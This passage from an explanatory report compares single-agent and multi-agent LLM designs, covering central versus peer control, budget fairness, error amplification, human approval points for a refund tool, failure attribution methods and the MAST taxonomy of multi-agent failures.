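| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | −3% | −5% | −15% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | −19% | −6% | +2% |

Success rates under central and peer control differed by no more than about five percentage points on any benchmark. The choice between a single agent and a team mattered much more. Switching from one agent to an orchestrated team raised the success rate by 28 points on the finance benchmark and lowered it by 29 on the planning benchmark.

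The finance tasks are easier to divide usefully among agents than the planning tasks. On a finance question about a merger, the single agent searched the news and then company filings, and after seven turns its research was still too limited. An orchestrator could have three agents research the news, the filings and the effects on the business at the same time. In PlanCraft, the planning test, an agent crafts objects from the materials it has. To make a diorite wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite into place and crafted the wall. The orchestrated team had one agent look up the recipe, another check the materials and a third craft the wall. The lookup was instant and every agent could already see the materials, so only the third agent's work was necessary.

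*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) compares one agent with three on sequential and independent work. In the sequential example, a job has three steps that must happen in order, each using 100 tokens. One agent uses 300 tokens. Three agents need two handoffs, and if each takes 25 tokens to write and 20 for the receiver to work out what it missed, the total is 390. With a fixed budget, that leaves 90 fewer tokens for the work itself. But if the job consists of three separate investigations of eight minutes each, one agent takes 24 minutes, while three agents working in parallel take ten, including two minutes for assigning the work and combining the results. These examples concern token use and speed, but the finance results suggest that dividing separate investigations can improve accuracy too.

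When Kim and colleagues later tested three newer models on the same web browsing benchmark, the better multi-agent design depended on the model. Peers did better than an orchestrated team with Gemini 3 Pro (50% against 44%), worse with Gemini 3 Flash (40% against 48%), and the same with GPT-5.2 (48% each). A single agent scored lower than both designs with every model (36%, 34% and 45%, respectively). A developer who chose peer control for Gemini 3 Flash because of the 9.2% gain in the main study would have got worse results than with an orchestrator.

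Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models in the orchestrated design. In each of the three model families, a weak orchestrator with strong workers beat a strong orchestrator with weak workers by two to five percentage points. The gaps are small, but they are evidence against spending most of the budget on the orchestrator.

### How equal the budgets were

Kim and colleagues report that every design used about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, but the teams took many more turns. The single agent averaged 7.2 turns, the orchestrated team 27.7 (285% more) and the peers 26.1 (263% more). At one point they describe these percentages as counts of messages between agents, but the percentages match the numbers of turns.

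The token efficiency figures don't fit equal budgets either. The single agent had about three times as many successes per token as the orchestrated team, but their overall success rates were almost equal (46.6% and 46.3%), so the team must have used about three times as many tokens. This may be because the 4,800 tokens cover only reasoning, not messages. The step limits were unequal too. A single agent could take ten steps, while three workers under an orchestrator could take up to 45 in total and three peers up to 27.

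The comparison between central and peer control is still reasonably fair, since the two used similar numbers of turns and tokens. The comparison with a single agent favours the teams, which had a larger budget. This makes the planning result more convincing, because the teams did worse despite that advantage. It weakens the finance result, because a single agent had to stop at its tenth step, while a team could keep searching.

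Larger teams need disproportionately more turns. A formula that Kim and colleagues fitted to their results predicts 157 turns for ten agents, about 22 times as many as for one.

### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. They derived the threshold from a regression, an equation fitted to all 260 results. One term multiplies the single agent's score by a measure of the number of agents, and its coefficient is negative, so extra agents help less as the single agent gets better.

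This is partly because a single agent that succeeds 35% of the time leaves room for a gain of 65 percentage points, while one that succeeds 80% of the time leaves room for only 20.

The evidence for a threshold at 45% is weaker than the conclusion suggests. If all 260 results count as independent, the term behind the threshold has a p-value of 0.004, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce an effect this large. But the results come from only six benchmarks, and allowing for that raises the p-value to 0.105, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Kim and colleagues still call the finding robust because another term, the single agent's score by itself, remains significant. But that term mostly reflects that tasks which are easy for one agent are also easy for a team, so it doesn't show that extra agents stop helping.

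They also checked the rule on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, where it was correct for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The check compared the single agent with the best of the four teams, and the best of four noisy scores will often beat one score by luck. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash on Terminal-Bench counted as a success for teams because the best team completed four of 20 tasks and the single agent completed three. Of the six models below the threshold on that benchmark, the orchestrated team did better than the single agent with two, worse with two and the same with two. A low single-agent score is therefore not enough reason to add an orchestrator.

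A team can still help when a single agent already scores high. On Workbench, the peers did slightly better than a single agent that succeeded 62.9% of the time. On long command-line tasks, which suit a team that divides its work, two DeLM agents beat a single agent that succeeded more than 70% of the time. With Claude Opus 5.5, the two agents also cost less, so a bigger budget doesn't explain that gain. How well a job divides is probably a better guide than the 45% threshold to whether a team will help, especially as newer models exceed that threshold on more and more tasks.

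Kim and colleagues' equation can also be used to choose a design for a given task and model. Within the benchmarks it was fitted to, the choice was the best design 87% of the time. For the three newer models on web browsing, the choice was always the hybrid design, which was never the best.

### What the factor of 17.2 measures

According to the study's abstract, independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while central coordination limits this to 4.4 times. The 17.2 figure cannot mean that independent agents fail on 17.2 times as many tasks as a single agent. The single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks, so even a team that failed on every task would fail only 1.9 times as often.

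The factors are estimates, based on token counts in the traces, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. They are 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for peers and 4.4 for an orchestrated team. The highest figure is hard to interpret because the independent agents exchanged no messages and took only 58% more turns than the single agent.

The revised study reports that multi-agent teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. The average success rates imply slightly lower ratios of 1.18 for independent agents, 1.01 for orchestrated teams and 0.98 for peer teams, so on average the last two failed about as often as a single agent.

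Error amplification also has no significant effect of its own in the regression (p = 0.658). Its interaction with the single agent's score is significant (p = 0.022), but Kim and colleagues gave each design one error amplification value for all benchmarks. With only five values, the regression can do little to separate error amplification from other differences between the designs.

A simple model shows what a checker can contribute. Suppose a job has *n* parts, each part goes wrong with probability *p*, the errors are independent, and the job fails if any part is wrong. All the parts are right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so

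probability of failure = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a checker catches and corrects a share *d* of the errors, each part stays wrong with probability *p*(1 − *d*), and

probability of failure = 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))ⁿ

If a task has four parts, each with a 10% chance of error, a checker that catches three quarters of the errors cuts the chance of failure from 34% to 10%.

Banu derives the same formulas and defines amplification as the job's probability of failure divided by *p*. Amplification can't exceed *n*, because the chance that at least one part is wrong is at most the sum of the separate chances, *np*. In the example, amplification is 3.4 without the checker and just under 1 with it. A factor of 17.2 would require at least 18 parts, but the teams in the main comparison had three workers. Banu still describes the 17.2 as a ratio of error rates, but warns against putting it into the formulas.

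The model is a stronger argument for checking work than for central control. One agent that did all four parts alone would also fail 34% of the time, so the failure rate rises with the number of parts, not the number of agents. The checker could be an orchestrator, a peer or the same agent on a second pass.

A real checker may also be much less effective than the one in the example. In Kim and colleagues' study, designs with some form of checking reduced factual errors by 22.7% on average. With *d* = 0.227, the probability of failure falls only from 34% to about 28%. A checker can also introduce errors. If the example's checker, which catches three quarters of the errors, also spoils 2% of the correct parts, the job fails 16% of the time instead of 10%.

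### Settings between central and peer control

Peng and colleagues tested fifteen settings ranging from central control to peer control, all with the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B, and the same five agents. In the most centralized setting, a manager receives the whole request, plans the steps, picks an agent for each and reviews the result. In the most peer-led setting, the whole request goes to AgentNet.

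In the thirteen settings between them, a separate coordinator splits the request into pieces and sends each piece at random to either the central manager or AgentNet. In the lower half of the scale, the pieces are small, and the probability that a piece goes to AgentNet rises from almost zero to one. In the upper half, the pieces are larger, and the probability starts again from almost zero. AgentNet therefore receives every piece at exactly 0.5, but the manager receives nearly all of them at 0.5001, so the middle of the scale is not an even mixture.

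The tests include BBH, a collection of varied reasoning problems; AIME, a mathematics competition; R-Bench-T, a set of graduate-level questions; and SMFR, a set of artificial financial questions designed to divide easily among agents. The table gives accuracy in percent. Peng and colleagues calculated the variance ratio by dividing the variance between repeated runs with larger pieces by the variance with small ones.

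| Test | Whole request, central | Whole request, peer | Small pieces, nearly all central | Small pieces, all peer | Best setting | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 21.7 | 95.3 | 75.0 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 1.1 |
| AIME | 61.9 | 48.1 | 60.0 | 58.1 | 66.7 | 1.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 66.2 | 84.1 | 82.4 | 85.6 | 85.6 | 3.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, with experience from MMLU-Pro | 70.5 | 64.3 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 84.8 | 1.2 |
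| R-Bench-T | 55.8 | 55.4 | 63.3 | 69.8 | 73.0 | 2.4 |
| SMFR | 24.3 | 4.2 | 41.1 | 34.4 | 41.1 | 4.0 |

Neither central nor peer control is consistently better with whole requests. Peer control leads by 74 points on BBH, and central control leads by 20 points on SMFR.

Central control as such can't explain most of the 74-point gap between peer and central control on BBH. Splitting the requests into small pieces raised the central system's score from 21.7% to 75.0%, even though each piece had only a one in 5,000 chance of going to AgentNet, so nearly all the work was still under central control. Splitting gives each agent a narrower job, gives each piece its own plan and review, and changes how the system puts together the final answer. Peng and colleagues couldn't separate these effects. Because the same model scored 95.3% under peer control, the very low score of 21.7% may also mean that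 the manager handled whole BBH questions badly, for example by returning answers in the wrong form.

Peer control had another advantage on BBH because AgentNet's agents draw on experience from earlier tasks, which in all but one row of the table were 634 other BBH questions. More relevant experience didn't always help. When Peng and colleagues replaced the BBH experience with experience from MMLU-Pro, AgentNet's accuracy on whole MMLU-Pro questions fell from 84.1% to an average of 64.3% over two runs, which scored about 46% and 82%.

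The choice between central and peer control usually mattered much less once the requests were split into small pieces. The gap between the two fell from 74 points to 13 on BBH, from 20 to 7 on SMFR and from 18 to 3 on MMLU-Pro. On R-Bench-T, however, it grew from less than one point to more than six.

An intermediate setting had the highest average in five of the six rows, but this is weak evidence for combining the two kinds of control, because thirteen of the fifteen settings were intermediate. If all fifteen were equally good, an intermediate one would have the highest average 87% of the time, so five out of six is about what chance would produce. The size of some gains is better evidence. The best intermediate setting beat the settings at both ends by 17 points on R-Bench-T and SMFR and by 14 on MMLU-Pro with its own experience. The gains of five points on AIME and less than two on the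 other MMLU-Pro row are within or close to the variation between runs.

Even the large gains don't show that mixing helps. The best settings on R-Bench-T and SMFR sent nearly every piece to the central manager, and the best setting in the first MMLU-Pro row sent every piece to AgentNet. In the second MMLU-Pro row, an even mixture only tied with nearly complete central control. Only AIME did clearly best with a mixture, with a fifth of the pieces going to AgentNet. The evidence for splitting requests before assigning them is much clearer than the evidence for any particular balance of control. For the support system, this would mean separating "I was charged twice" from "I can't log in" before choosing agents.

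Larger pieces gave less consistent results in every row, with 1.1 to 4 times the variance of small ones. Peng and colleagues suggest that a larger piece leaves more decisions to whichever part of the system receives it, so small early differences can lead to different answers. The exact ratios are very uncertain because each setting had only two or three runs, but all six are above 1, which is some evidence of a real effect.

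The budgets weren't fully equal in this study either. The central manager could plan up to twelve times, while AgentNet could forward a task three times and execute it five times. The two systems also ran the model with different amounts of randomness. The five agents differed only in a list of numbers describing their supposed strengths, and none had special tools or private information. Choosing the right agent matters much more when, for example, only one of them can look up invoices.

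### Fixed order against a coordinator

Dochkina's fixed-order design also mixes control and freedom, since agents take turns but choose their own roles. It outscored a coordinator when both used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and again when both used DeepSeek v3.2 (0.829 against 0.738) or GLM-5 (0.800 against 0.713).

The two designs made almost the same number of model calls, 16 for the fixed order and 17 for the coordinator. But calls are a poor measure of budget when later agents have to read everything earlier ones wrote. With DeepSeek, Dochkina's efficiency figures imply about 28,000 tokens per task for the coordinator and 47,000 for the fixed order. The fixed order is also slower, because its 16 calls run one after another, while the coordinator's agents all start together after one planning call.

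In a separate test on simple tasks, Dochkina increased the number of agents from 64 to 256. Quality stayed the same, and about 45% of the agents in the largest group chose not to take part. Dochkina didn't test an agent working alone, so it's unclear from the study whether those tasks needed a team. Peng and colleagues didn't test one either.

### One agent with the same budget

Two Stanford researchers, Tran and Kiela, compared single agents with teams on equal budgets. They concluded that most of the teams' apparent advantage comes from using more computation, according to The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*. *Stanford Refutes Multi-Agent AI*, a post on the developer site Coder Legion, says they tested one agent against five team designs on questions that require combining several facts. Budgets ranged from 100 to 10,000 thinking tokens,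 and the single agent was more accurate with all three model families tested.

These questions test reasoning more than long work with tools, so the result doesn't contradict DeLM's. In the article *Are you paying an AI ‘swarm tax’?*, Tran says one agent is often enough when a task is hard because it requires deep reasoning. A team is easier to justify when the relevant material is scattered or the context has degraded. This fits the finance results, where the answers depended on several separate sources.

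A developer can also spend the extra budget on asking one model the same question several times and taking the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared this method with teams designed by software. Those teams consistently did worse, including on web browsing, and cost up to ten times as much. The comparison doesn't cover teams that people design for a particular job, such as the support system.

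Jwalapuram and colleagues also tested whether the agents' roles helped. In DyLAN, a system that scores how much each agent contributes, they replaced experts chosen for the task with identical general assistants. Accuracy went from 53.40% to 54.41%. The difference is too small to show that the assistants were better, but it suggests the expert roles weren't helping. DyLAN also tended to give the first agent the highest score, whatever its role. The researchers conclude that the gains from such systems come from sampling more answers, not from expertise.

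*Single-Agent Generation Surpasses Multi-Agent Systems in Semantic Diversity*, by Cui, Peng and colleagues, found that one agent produced more varied ideas than a team on open-ended creative tasks when both had the same prompts. This weakens another argument for teams, that several agents will produce a wider range of ideas. Earlier studies often gave the team more varied prompts as well as more agents, so the prompts may have made the team's ideas more varied.

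These results support Anthropic's advice to use fewer subagents. In the support system, one agent could load the billing instructions to check the two charges, then the account instructions to deal with the login. It would keep both findings in its context, so the transaction number couldn't get lost in a handoff. Safety could still justify a separate refunds agent, even if that agent didn't improve the answers.

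The company would need a fairly large test to find out which design works best for its own customers. If a system succeeds about half the time, the margin of error on its success rate is roughly 22 percentage points with 20 conversations, 10 points with 100 and 5 points with 400. Central and peer control differed by five points or less in Kim and colleagues' study, so a test on 20 conversations would barely help the company choose between them. The company should run every design on the same several hundred conversations, include a single agent, and count all the tokens each design uses, including those in messages between agents.

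## Who is in control, and how predictable is the result?

Central and peer control had similar success rates in Kim and colleagues' tests, so a company may choose between them for other reasons. For the support system, it might care more about whether someone can stop a wrong refund and whether the developers can later work out what caused it.

### Five parts of control

Control over a multi-agent system has at least five parts: who can veto an action, where a person can approve or stop it, where permissions and budgets apply, who owns the final reply, and where decisions are logged. A design can centralise some of these and leave others to individual agents.

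| Part of control | Triage with handoffs | Orchestrator | Managed group chat | Peer network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can veto an action | The agent that holds the conversation, or a check on the tool | The orchestrator before it assigns the task, then a check on the tool | The manager before it selects the agent, then a check on the tool | The agent that has the task, or a check on the tool |
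| Where a person can approve or stop | At a sensitive tool call | At the plan, between steps, or at a sensitive tool call | Between turns, or at a sensitive tool call | At a sensitive tool call |
| Where permissions and budgets apply | Each agent's tools, the permitted transfers, and a cap on transfers | Each worker's tools and the orchestrator's round limit | Each agent's tools and the manager's round limit | Each agent's tools and links, and a shared counter if the developer adds one |
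| Who owns the final reply | The last specialist | The orchestrator | Depends on the application | The agent that finishes the work |
| Where the decision log is | In the conversation's record of transfers | In the orchestrator's context | In the shared transcript and the manager's record | With each agent, unless a program collects it |

An orchestrator can refuse to assign a refund. Once it assigns one, the refunds agent calls the refund tool, so only a check on that tool can stop the payment. A triage agent has even less control, since it hands the conversation to another agent after its first choice.

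Automatic checks may not run where a developer expects. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, an input check runs only for the first agent in a chain, and an output check runs only for the agent that writes the final reply. For example, an input check on a refunds agent won't run when a billing agent hands over the conversation. A tool check runs whenever an agent calls that tool, so OpenAI recommends putting checks next to any tool that has side effects.

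Human approval can be added at the same point. When an agent calls a tool that needs approval, the program saves the state of the run and pauses. Once someone approves or rejects the call, the run continues from that state. This also works after a handoff, or when the agent making the call is itself a tool of another agent, so a company can have a person approve refunds without using an orchestrator. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends blocking the action if the reviewer doesn't respond in time. The same rule would suit refunds, because a late refund is easier to correct than a wrong one.

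Splitting work among agents limits their permissions only if they have different tools. In a newer OpenAI beta feature, a root agent creates subagents and writes the final response itself. The subagents share its model and tools, so if the root agent can issue refunds, every subagent can too.

An orchestrator's round limit covers the whole run, but five peers that can each make ten model calls could make 50 in total. To cap that total, the developer has to add a counter that the peers share.

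### Three meanings of "predictable"

A system can be predictable because it chooses the same agent for the same input, gives the same answer each time, or follows only paths known beforehand. It can have one of these properties without the others. A fixed pipeline runs the same agents in the same order every time, but their models can still write different answers. The support system could start with either billing or account access and end with the same reply. Consistent answers also depend on how the system divides the work. Peng and colleagues found that larger pieces gave up to four times the variance of small ones.

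A central coordinator doesn't necessarily make the choice of agent more repeatable. Suppose an orchestrator's model makes three choices, each time picking one agent with probability 0.8 and two others with probability 0.1 each. Two runs make the same choice at a given step with probability 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66. If the choices are independent, both runs pick the same sequence of agents about 29% of the time (0.66³).

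Now suppose peers make the three choices, but the developer's list of permitted transfers leaves only one option at two of the steps. At the remaining step, the agent chooses between two receivers with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, so two runs follow the same path 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The peers' path is more repeatable because they have fewer options. A coordinator that followed fixed rules would make the same choices every time.

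### Counting the possible paths

If five agents can each transfer to any of the others, every transfer has four options, so there are 4ᵏ possible sequences of *k* transfers from a given first agent. An orchestrator has more possible sequences because it can also choose the same worker twice in a row.

| Design | 3 choices after the first agent | 5 choices | 10 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pipeline | 1 | 1 | 1 |
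| Five peers, each with two permitted receivers | 8 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Five peers, each free to transfer to any other | 64 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| Orchestrator free to choose any of five workers | 125 | 3,125 | 9,765,625 |

Limiting which transfers are allowed can greatly reduce the number of possible sequences. In LlamaIndex's report-writing example, only the writer can choose which agent to transfer to, so there are 32 possible sequences of ten transfers starting from the research agent. If each of the three agents could transfer to either of the others, there would be 1,024.

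A developer can check some properties of a system without testing every path. Suppose the triage agent can transfer only to billing or account access, those two can transfer to each other, and only billing can transfer to refunds. Every path to the refunds agent then goes through billing. Docker's toolkit makes this kind of check easier because an agent can hand over only to agents declared in the same configuration file. The same guarantee holds for an orchestrator if code prevents it from calling refunds before billing has returned a result.

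The guarantee is limited because the billing agent could still misread the invoices. Counting transfers also leaves out what each agent does during its turn, such as which tools it calls.

### Why repeated runs differ

Developers usually debug one run at a time, which makes it hard to see how runs vary. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for comparing repeated runs of an orchestrated system. A developer used it to examine five runs of the same task, in which Magentic-One had to work out which trades would rebalance an investment portfolio. The agents had to read the holdings from files, look up prices and an exchange rate, and then write and run a program.

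None of the five runs finished the task, but the orchestrator's choices varied and the runs failed at different stages. In some, the file agent couldn't find the files it needed. In others, the web agent kept returning to the same sites until they blocked it with a CAPTCHA. The runs that got further did so because the orchestrator stopped browsing and had another agent write a script to fetch the data.

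The developer concluded that the orchestrator was too slow to detect that browsing wasn't working, and suggested that repeated visits and human-verification pages should trigger a change of approach. Ordinary code could check for both, whereas Magentic-One's stall counter relies on the model's judgement.

InconLens compares runs by milestones, such as finding the exchange rate, because different runs may reach the same milestone through different agents. It converts the orchestrator's messages into embeddings and marks a possible new stage wherever two consecutive messages differ sharply in meaning. It leaves out the workers' messages at this step because they contain too much minor detail. An LLM then describes each stage, and the developer corrects the list.

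This method depends on an orchestrator that regularly states what the team should do next. For a peer network, Yan and colleagues suggest instructing each agent to report its information and intentions in a standard format. Five other experts tried the tool and found it fairly easy to use, and one said that comparing logs line by line used to take hours. They didn't try a rival tool, so the study can't show how much time the tool saves.

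### People editing an orchestrator's plan

If an orchestrator writes its plan before starting, a person can correct it before any agent acts. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13 people at an industrial research lab. The study's system displays the plan as a graph, in which each box is a subtask for one of four agents and the arrows show which results each subtask needs. Users can edit the graph directly or tell the planner in words what to change.

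Each participant worked on eight questions, four with a basic version of the editor and four with an advanced one. Every question came with a plan that could contain errors, which the participant had to fix to get the right answer. The advanced version could also rewrite only a selected part of the plan, and merge or split subtasks automatically. Participants produced slightly better plans with the basic version, although merging and splitting subtasks automatically took less mental effort than doing it by hand.

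Ten of the 13 participants preferred to inspect the plan thoroughly before running it, while the other three ran it early and used the failures to decide what to edit. Most of the participants' messages to the planner were instructions, and only nine of 178 described a problem and left the planner to find the solution. Participants therefore had to work out the repair themselves. They all used LLMs at least daily, and working out the repair would be harder for someone who knows less about LLMs or the task.

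The participants also checked less carefully as they got tired during sessions that lasted between 70 minutes and almost three hours. Early on, they examined intermediate results, but later they accepted answers that looked plausible. An employee who approves refunds all day would probably have the same problem, so it makes sense for the system to ask for approval only when an action is hard to undo.

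He and colleagues then tested how well an LLM planner follows a correct instruction. They took 200 good plans and broke them in known ways, for example by removing a step or assigning it to the wrong agent. This gave them 1,150 faulty plans, each with an instruction for repairing it. For the arithmetic problems, they also ran the repaired plans to check whether the answers were right.

| Repair | Planner rewrites the whole plan | Planner receives and rewrites only the selected part | Planner reads the whole plan but rewrites only the selected part |
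|---|---|---|---|
| Add a missing step | 86.0% | 12.8% | 37.8% |
| Change a step's description | 86.0% | 90.0% | 88.0% |
| Change the assigned agent | 86.0% | 80.0% | 72.0% |
| Average of all five repairs tested | 84.0% | 54.5% | 65.7% |

Rewriting the whole plan was more accurate than rewriting only the selected part, and it still changed less than 3% of the other steps on average. A new step usually has to connect to other steps, and the planner often got those connections wrong when it rewrote only the selected part. For a simple change, such as assigning a step to another agent, the user can edit the graph directly without using the planner.

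Approving a plan gives a person less control if the agents don't have to follow it. Magentic-One uses its plan as a hint, so the orchestrator could call the refunds agent early even if a reviewer had approved a plan to investigate the charges first. Most peer networks have no overall plan to approve, though a person could edit a shared task list like DeLM's.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

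When a run fails, the developer needs to find out which agent made the mistake that mattered, and when. This task is called failure attribution. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. If a run contains several, the earliest one counts:

*t*\* = min { *t* : *Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ₍ₜ₎) = 0 }

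Here τ is the original run, and τ₍ₜ₎ is the same run with a correct action at step *t* and later steps adjusted to match. *Z* is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The agent that acted at step *t*\* is responsible.

Suppose the billing agent mistakes two separate orders for a duplicate charge, the orchestrator accepts this, and the refunds agent returns $40. By this definition, the billing agent is responsible. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead assigns the failure to a later agent if that agent had the job of catching the mistake. The orchestrator would then be responsible if its job included checking the billing agent's findings. Responsibility therefore depends partly on which duties the developer has assigned, and a peer network may have no agent assigned to check.

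It takes people a long time to work out which agent and which step caused a failure. Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 systems, and three experts spent about 84 hours labelling them, or 27 minutes per failure. Each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels. The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find the errors by reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly choosing which half contained the error. Reading the whole log at once was best for identifying the agent responsible, and going step by step was usually best for finding the exact step.

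Chen and colleagues suspected that the logs were part of the problem, because they recorded each agent's outputs but not its inputs. In at least 21% of the 184 cases, a developer couldn't reliably identify the cause from such a log. The researchers collected 220 new failures with every agent's instructions, inputs and outputs. They also tested a method that reran the system from a suspected step to see whether a change there would have helped.

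More recent methods also trace how information moves between steps. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM to build a graph of which steps used the results of earlier ones, mark suspicious steps, and follow their effects through the run. In one example, an agent retrieved a table of films and a second agent overlooked one of them, so the final count was five instead of six. DeFA correctly identified the second agent's step as the source of the error, because the missing film was in the table that agent had received.

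| Test | Information in the log | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best result on each measure | Outputs only | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues | Inputs, outputs and system details | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, with reruns | Inputs, outputs and system details | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| DeFA with GLM-5.2, on Zhang and colleagues' failures | Outputs only | 72.3% | 52.7% |

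Part of DeFA's improvement comes from using a newer model. With GLM-5.2, the best of the three 2025 methods found the correct step 31.5% of the time, so DeFA itself added about 21 percentage points. DeFA still missed the exact step in almost half of the failures.

Deng and colleagues got much better results on a newer collection, Who&When Pro, where DeFA found the correct step 80.3% of the time. *ReCast* (2026) reports that the collection's creators inserted errors into successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed. This makes the labels more certain, but the errors are probably easier to find than natural ones. A simpler method, reading the whole log at once, found the correct step about 70% of the time.

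Most of these methods also assume that a failure has one cause, which Qi and colleagues consider too simple for real systems. If the billing agent misreads an invoice and the orchestrator fails to check it, a developer would want to fix both problems. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore combines several annotations of each run and allows more than one step to have caused the failure.

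A developer may not need to trace every failure to the right agent. All three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most Magentic-One failures, and that is often enough information to decide what to improve first.

### Do central logs make attribution easier?

An orchestrator's log helps because it puts the assignments and results in one place, which InconLens relies on. But the important mistake can still be hard to find, even in a complete central log. In Chen and colleagues' Magentic-One runs, attribution found the correct step 52% of the time when the error came in the last third of the run, but only 8% when it came in the first third. Most of that system's failures began early, with the orchestrator's first plans and assignments. A poor plan can look reasonable until the work based on it fails many steps later.

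None of these studies compares central and peer control on the same tasks, so they can't show how much a coordinator helps. The evidence for recording each agent's inputs is stronger. Suppose the account access agent leaves the account locked. A log of its inputs would show whether the billing agent's finding was lost in the transfer or the account access agent received it and made a mistake. A log of outputs might look the same in both cases.

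A developer can collect this information without centralising the decisions. Chen and colleagues recorded every request and response by placing a small program between the agents and their models, without changing the agents. The same approach would work for peers if all their model calls went through one program, but it is harder when different companies run the agents and don't share their logs. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) proposes making the text traceable as the agents generate it, so that someone can later identify which agent wrote each part.

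### One authority or several

According to Qi and colleagues, central control offers better oversight and clearer responsibility, while peer control is more resilient when a single agent fails. With an orchestrator, a company can inspect the work and intervene in one place. But the orchestrator also has authority over all the other agents, so a wrong decision can misdirect agents that would have worked well on their own. If it wrongly decides that both charges are errors and orders two refunds, a refunds agent that receives only the order lacks the information to catch the mistake.

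Estimates of how often orchestrators cause failures vary widely. In Chen and colleagues' collection, orchestrators and planners caused 18% to 29% of failures, while agents that browsed the web or edited code caused more. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) attributes most failures in four systems to the orchestrator, with a high of 79% in one that searched for and combined documents. That study used GPT-4o, now an old model, and sorted every failure into two groups: planning and routing errors, or tool errors. Problems such as a poor search strategy counted against the orchestrator, which may explain much of the difference.

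Peer control can limit the damage from one bad decision, but only if the developer limits which transfers each agent can make. If every agent can hand the conversation to refunds, a mistake by any of them can lead to a payment. Responsibility is also harder to assign. The billing agent might report a "likely duplicate" and leave the refunds agent to confirm it, while the refunds agent treats the report as confirmation.

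For the support system, the refund tool is the safest place to settle this. Before issuing a refund, it could require a transaction number, a record that the charge is a duplicate, and the customer's agreement. The record should come from the payment system, because a billing agent that misreads an invoice would also write a false record. The same requirements would then apply whether an orchestrator or a peer asked for the refund.

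## How does each design fail?

A check on the refund tool can stop a wrong payment, but it doesn't help a customer whose login problem never reaches the right agent, or whose request two agents keep passing back and forth. Central and peer designs tend to fail in different ways, although many failures have little to do with who chooses the next agent.

### Fourteen failure modes

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, a list of failures that many later studies use. Experts first read 150 traces and noted every failure without predefined categories. Three annotators then separately labelled about 15 traces over several rounds, revising the definitions until their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). An LLM then used the definitions to label more than 1,600 traces from seven systems.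 Its agreement with the experts was lower, at 0.77, so the failure frequencies are less certain than the definitions.

| Group | Failure mode | What happens | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task | An agent ignores a requirement in the request | 11.8% |
| System design | Disobeying the role | An agent does work that belongs to another | 1.5% |
| System design | Step repetition | An agent repeats a step that is already finished | 15.7% |
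| System design | Loss of history | An agent loses recent messages and returns to an earlier state | 2.8% |
| System design | Unaware of stopping conditions | Work continues after it should have ended | 12.4% |
| Between agents | Conversation reset | The agents start again and lose their progress | 2.2% |
| Between agents | No request for clarification | An agent guesses when the information is unclear | 6.8% |
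| Between agents | Task derailment | The agents drift to a different task | 7.4% |
| Between agents | Withheld information | An agent doesn't share a fact that another needs | 0.8% |
| Between agents | Ignored input | An agent disregards what another told it | 1.9% |
| Between agents | Mismatch of reasoning and action | An agent reasons one way and acts another | 13.2% |
| Verification | Premature termination | The run ends before the work is done | 6.2% |
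| Verification | Missing or incomplete check | Nobody checks the result properly | 8.2% |
| Verification | Incorrect check | A checker approves a wrong result | 9.1% |

Four of these modes are scheduling failures. The system may stop a run too late or too early, an agent may guess instead of asking, or an agent may repeat a step, often because it was given the same work twice. Together these modes make up 41% of the failures, but scheduling probably accounts for less than that, because an agent can also repeat a step within its own turn.

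Misrouting isn't on the list, probably because several of the seven systems, such as the software-writing teams ChatDev and MetaGPT, run their agents in a mostly fixed order. A support system with a triage agent has many more chances to choose the wrong agent.

A failure can be common without causing a run to fail. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to newer models and compared failed runs with successful ones. Incorrect checks distinguished the two groups better than any other type of failure. With Gemini 3 Flash, they appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, they appeared in 94% of failed runs but also in 50% of successful ones.

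Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair ChatDev, which completed 25.0% of a small set of programming tasks. Clearer role instructions raised this to 34.4%. A new stopping rule raised it to 40.6% by letting work go back for revision until a lead agent confirmed that the team had dealt with every review comment. The system still failed on more than half of the tasks.

*Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares MAST labels across communication structures. Centralised systems had a disproportionate number of verification failures, including runs that ended too early. In decentralised systems, agents tended to wait for one another or confuse their roles. The evidence on decentralised systems is weaker because the main collection included no such systems, and many of the traces the researchers added contain faults they inserted themselves.

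### When a coordinator fails

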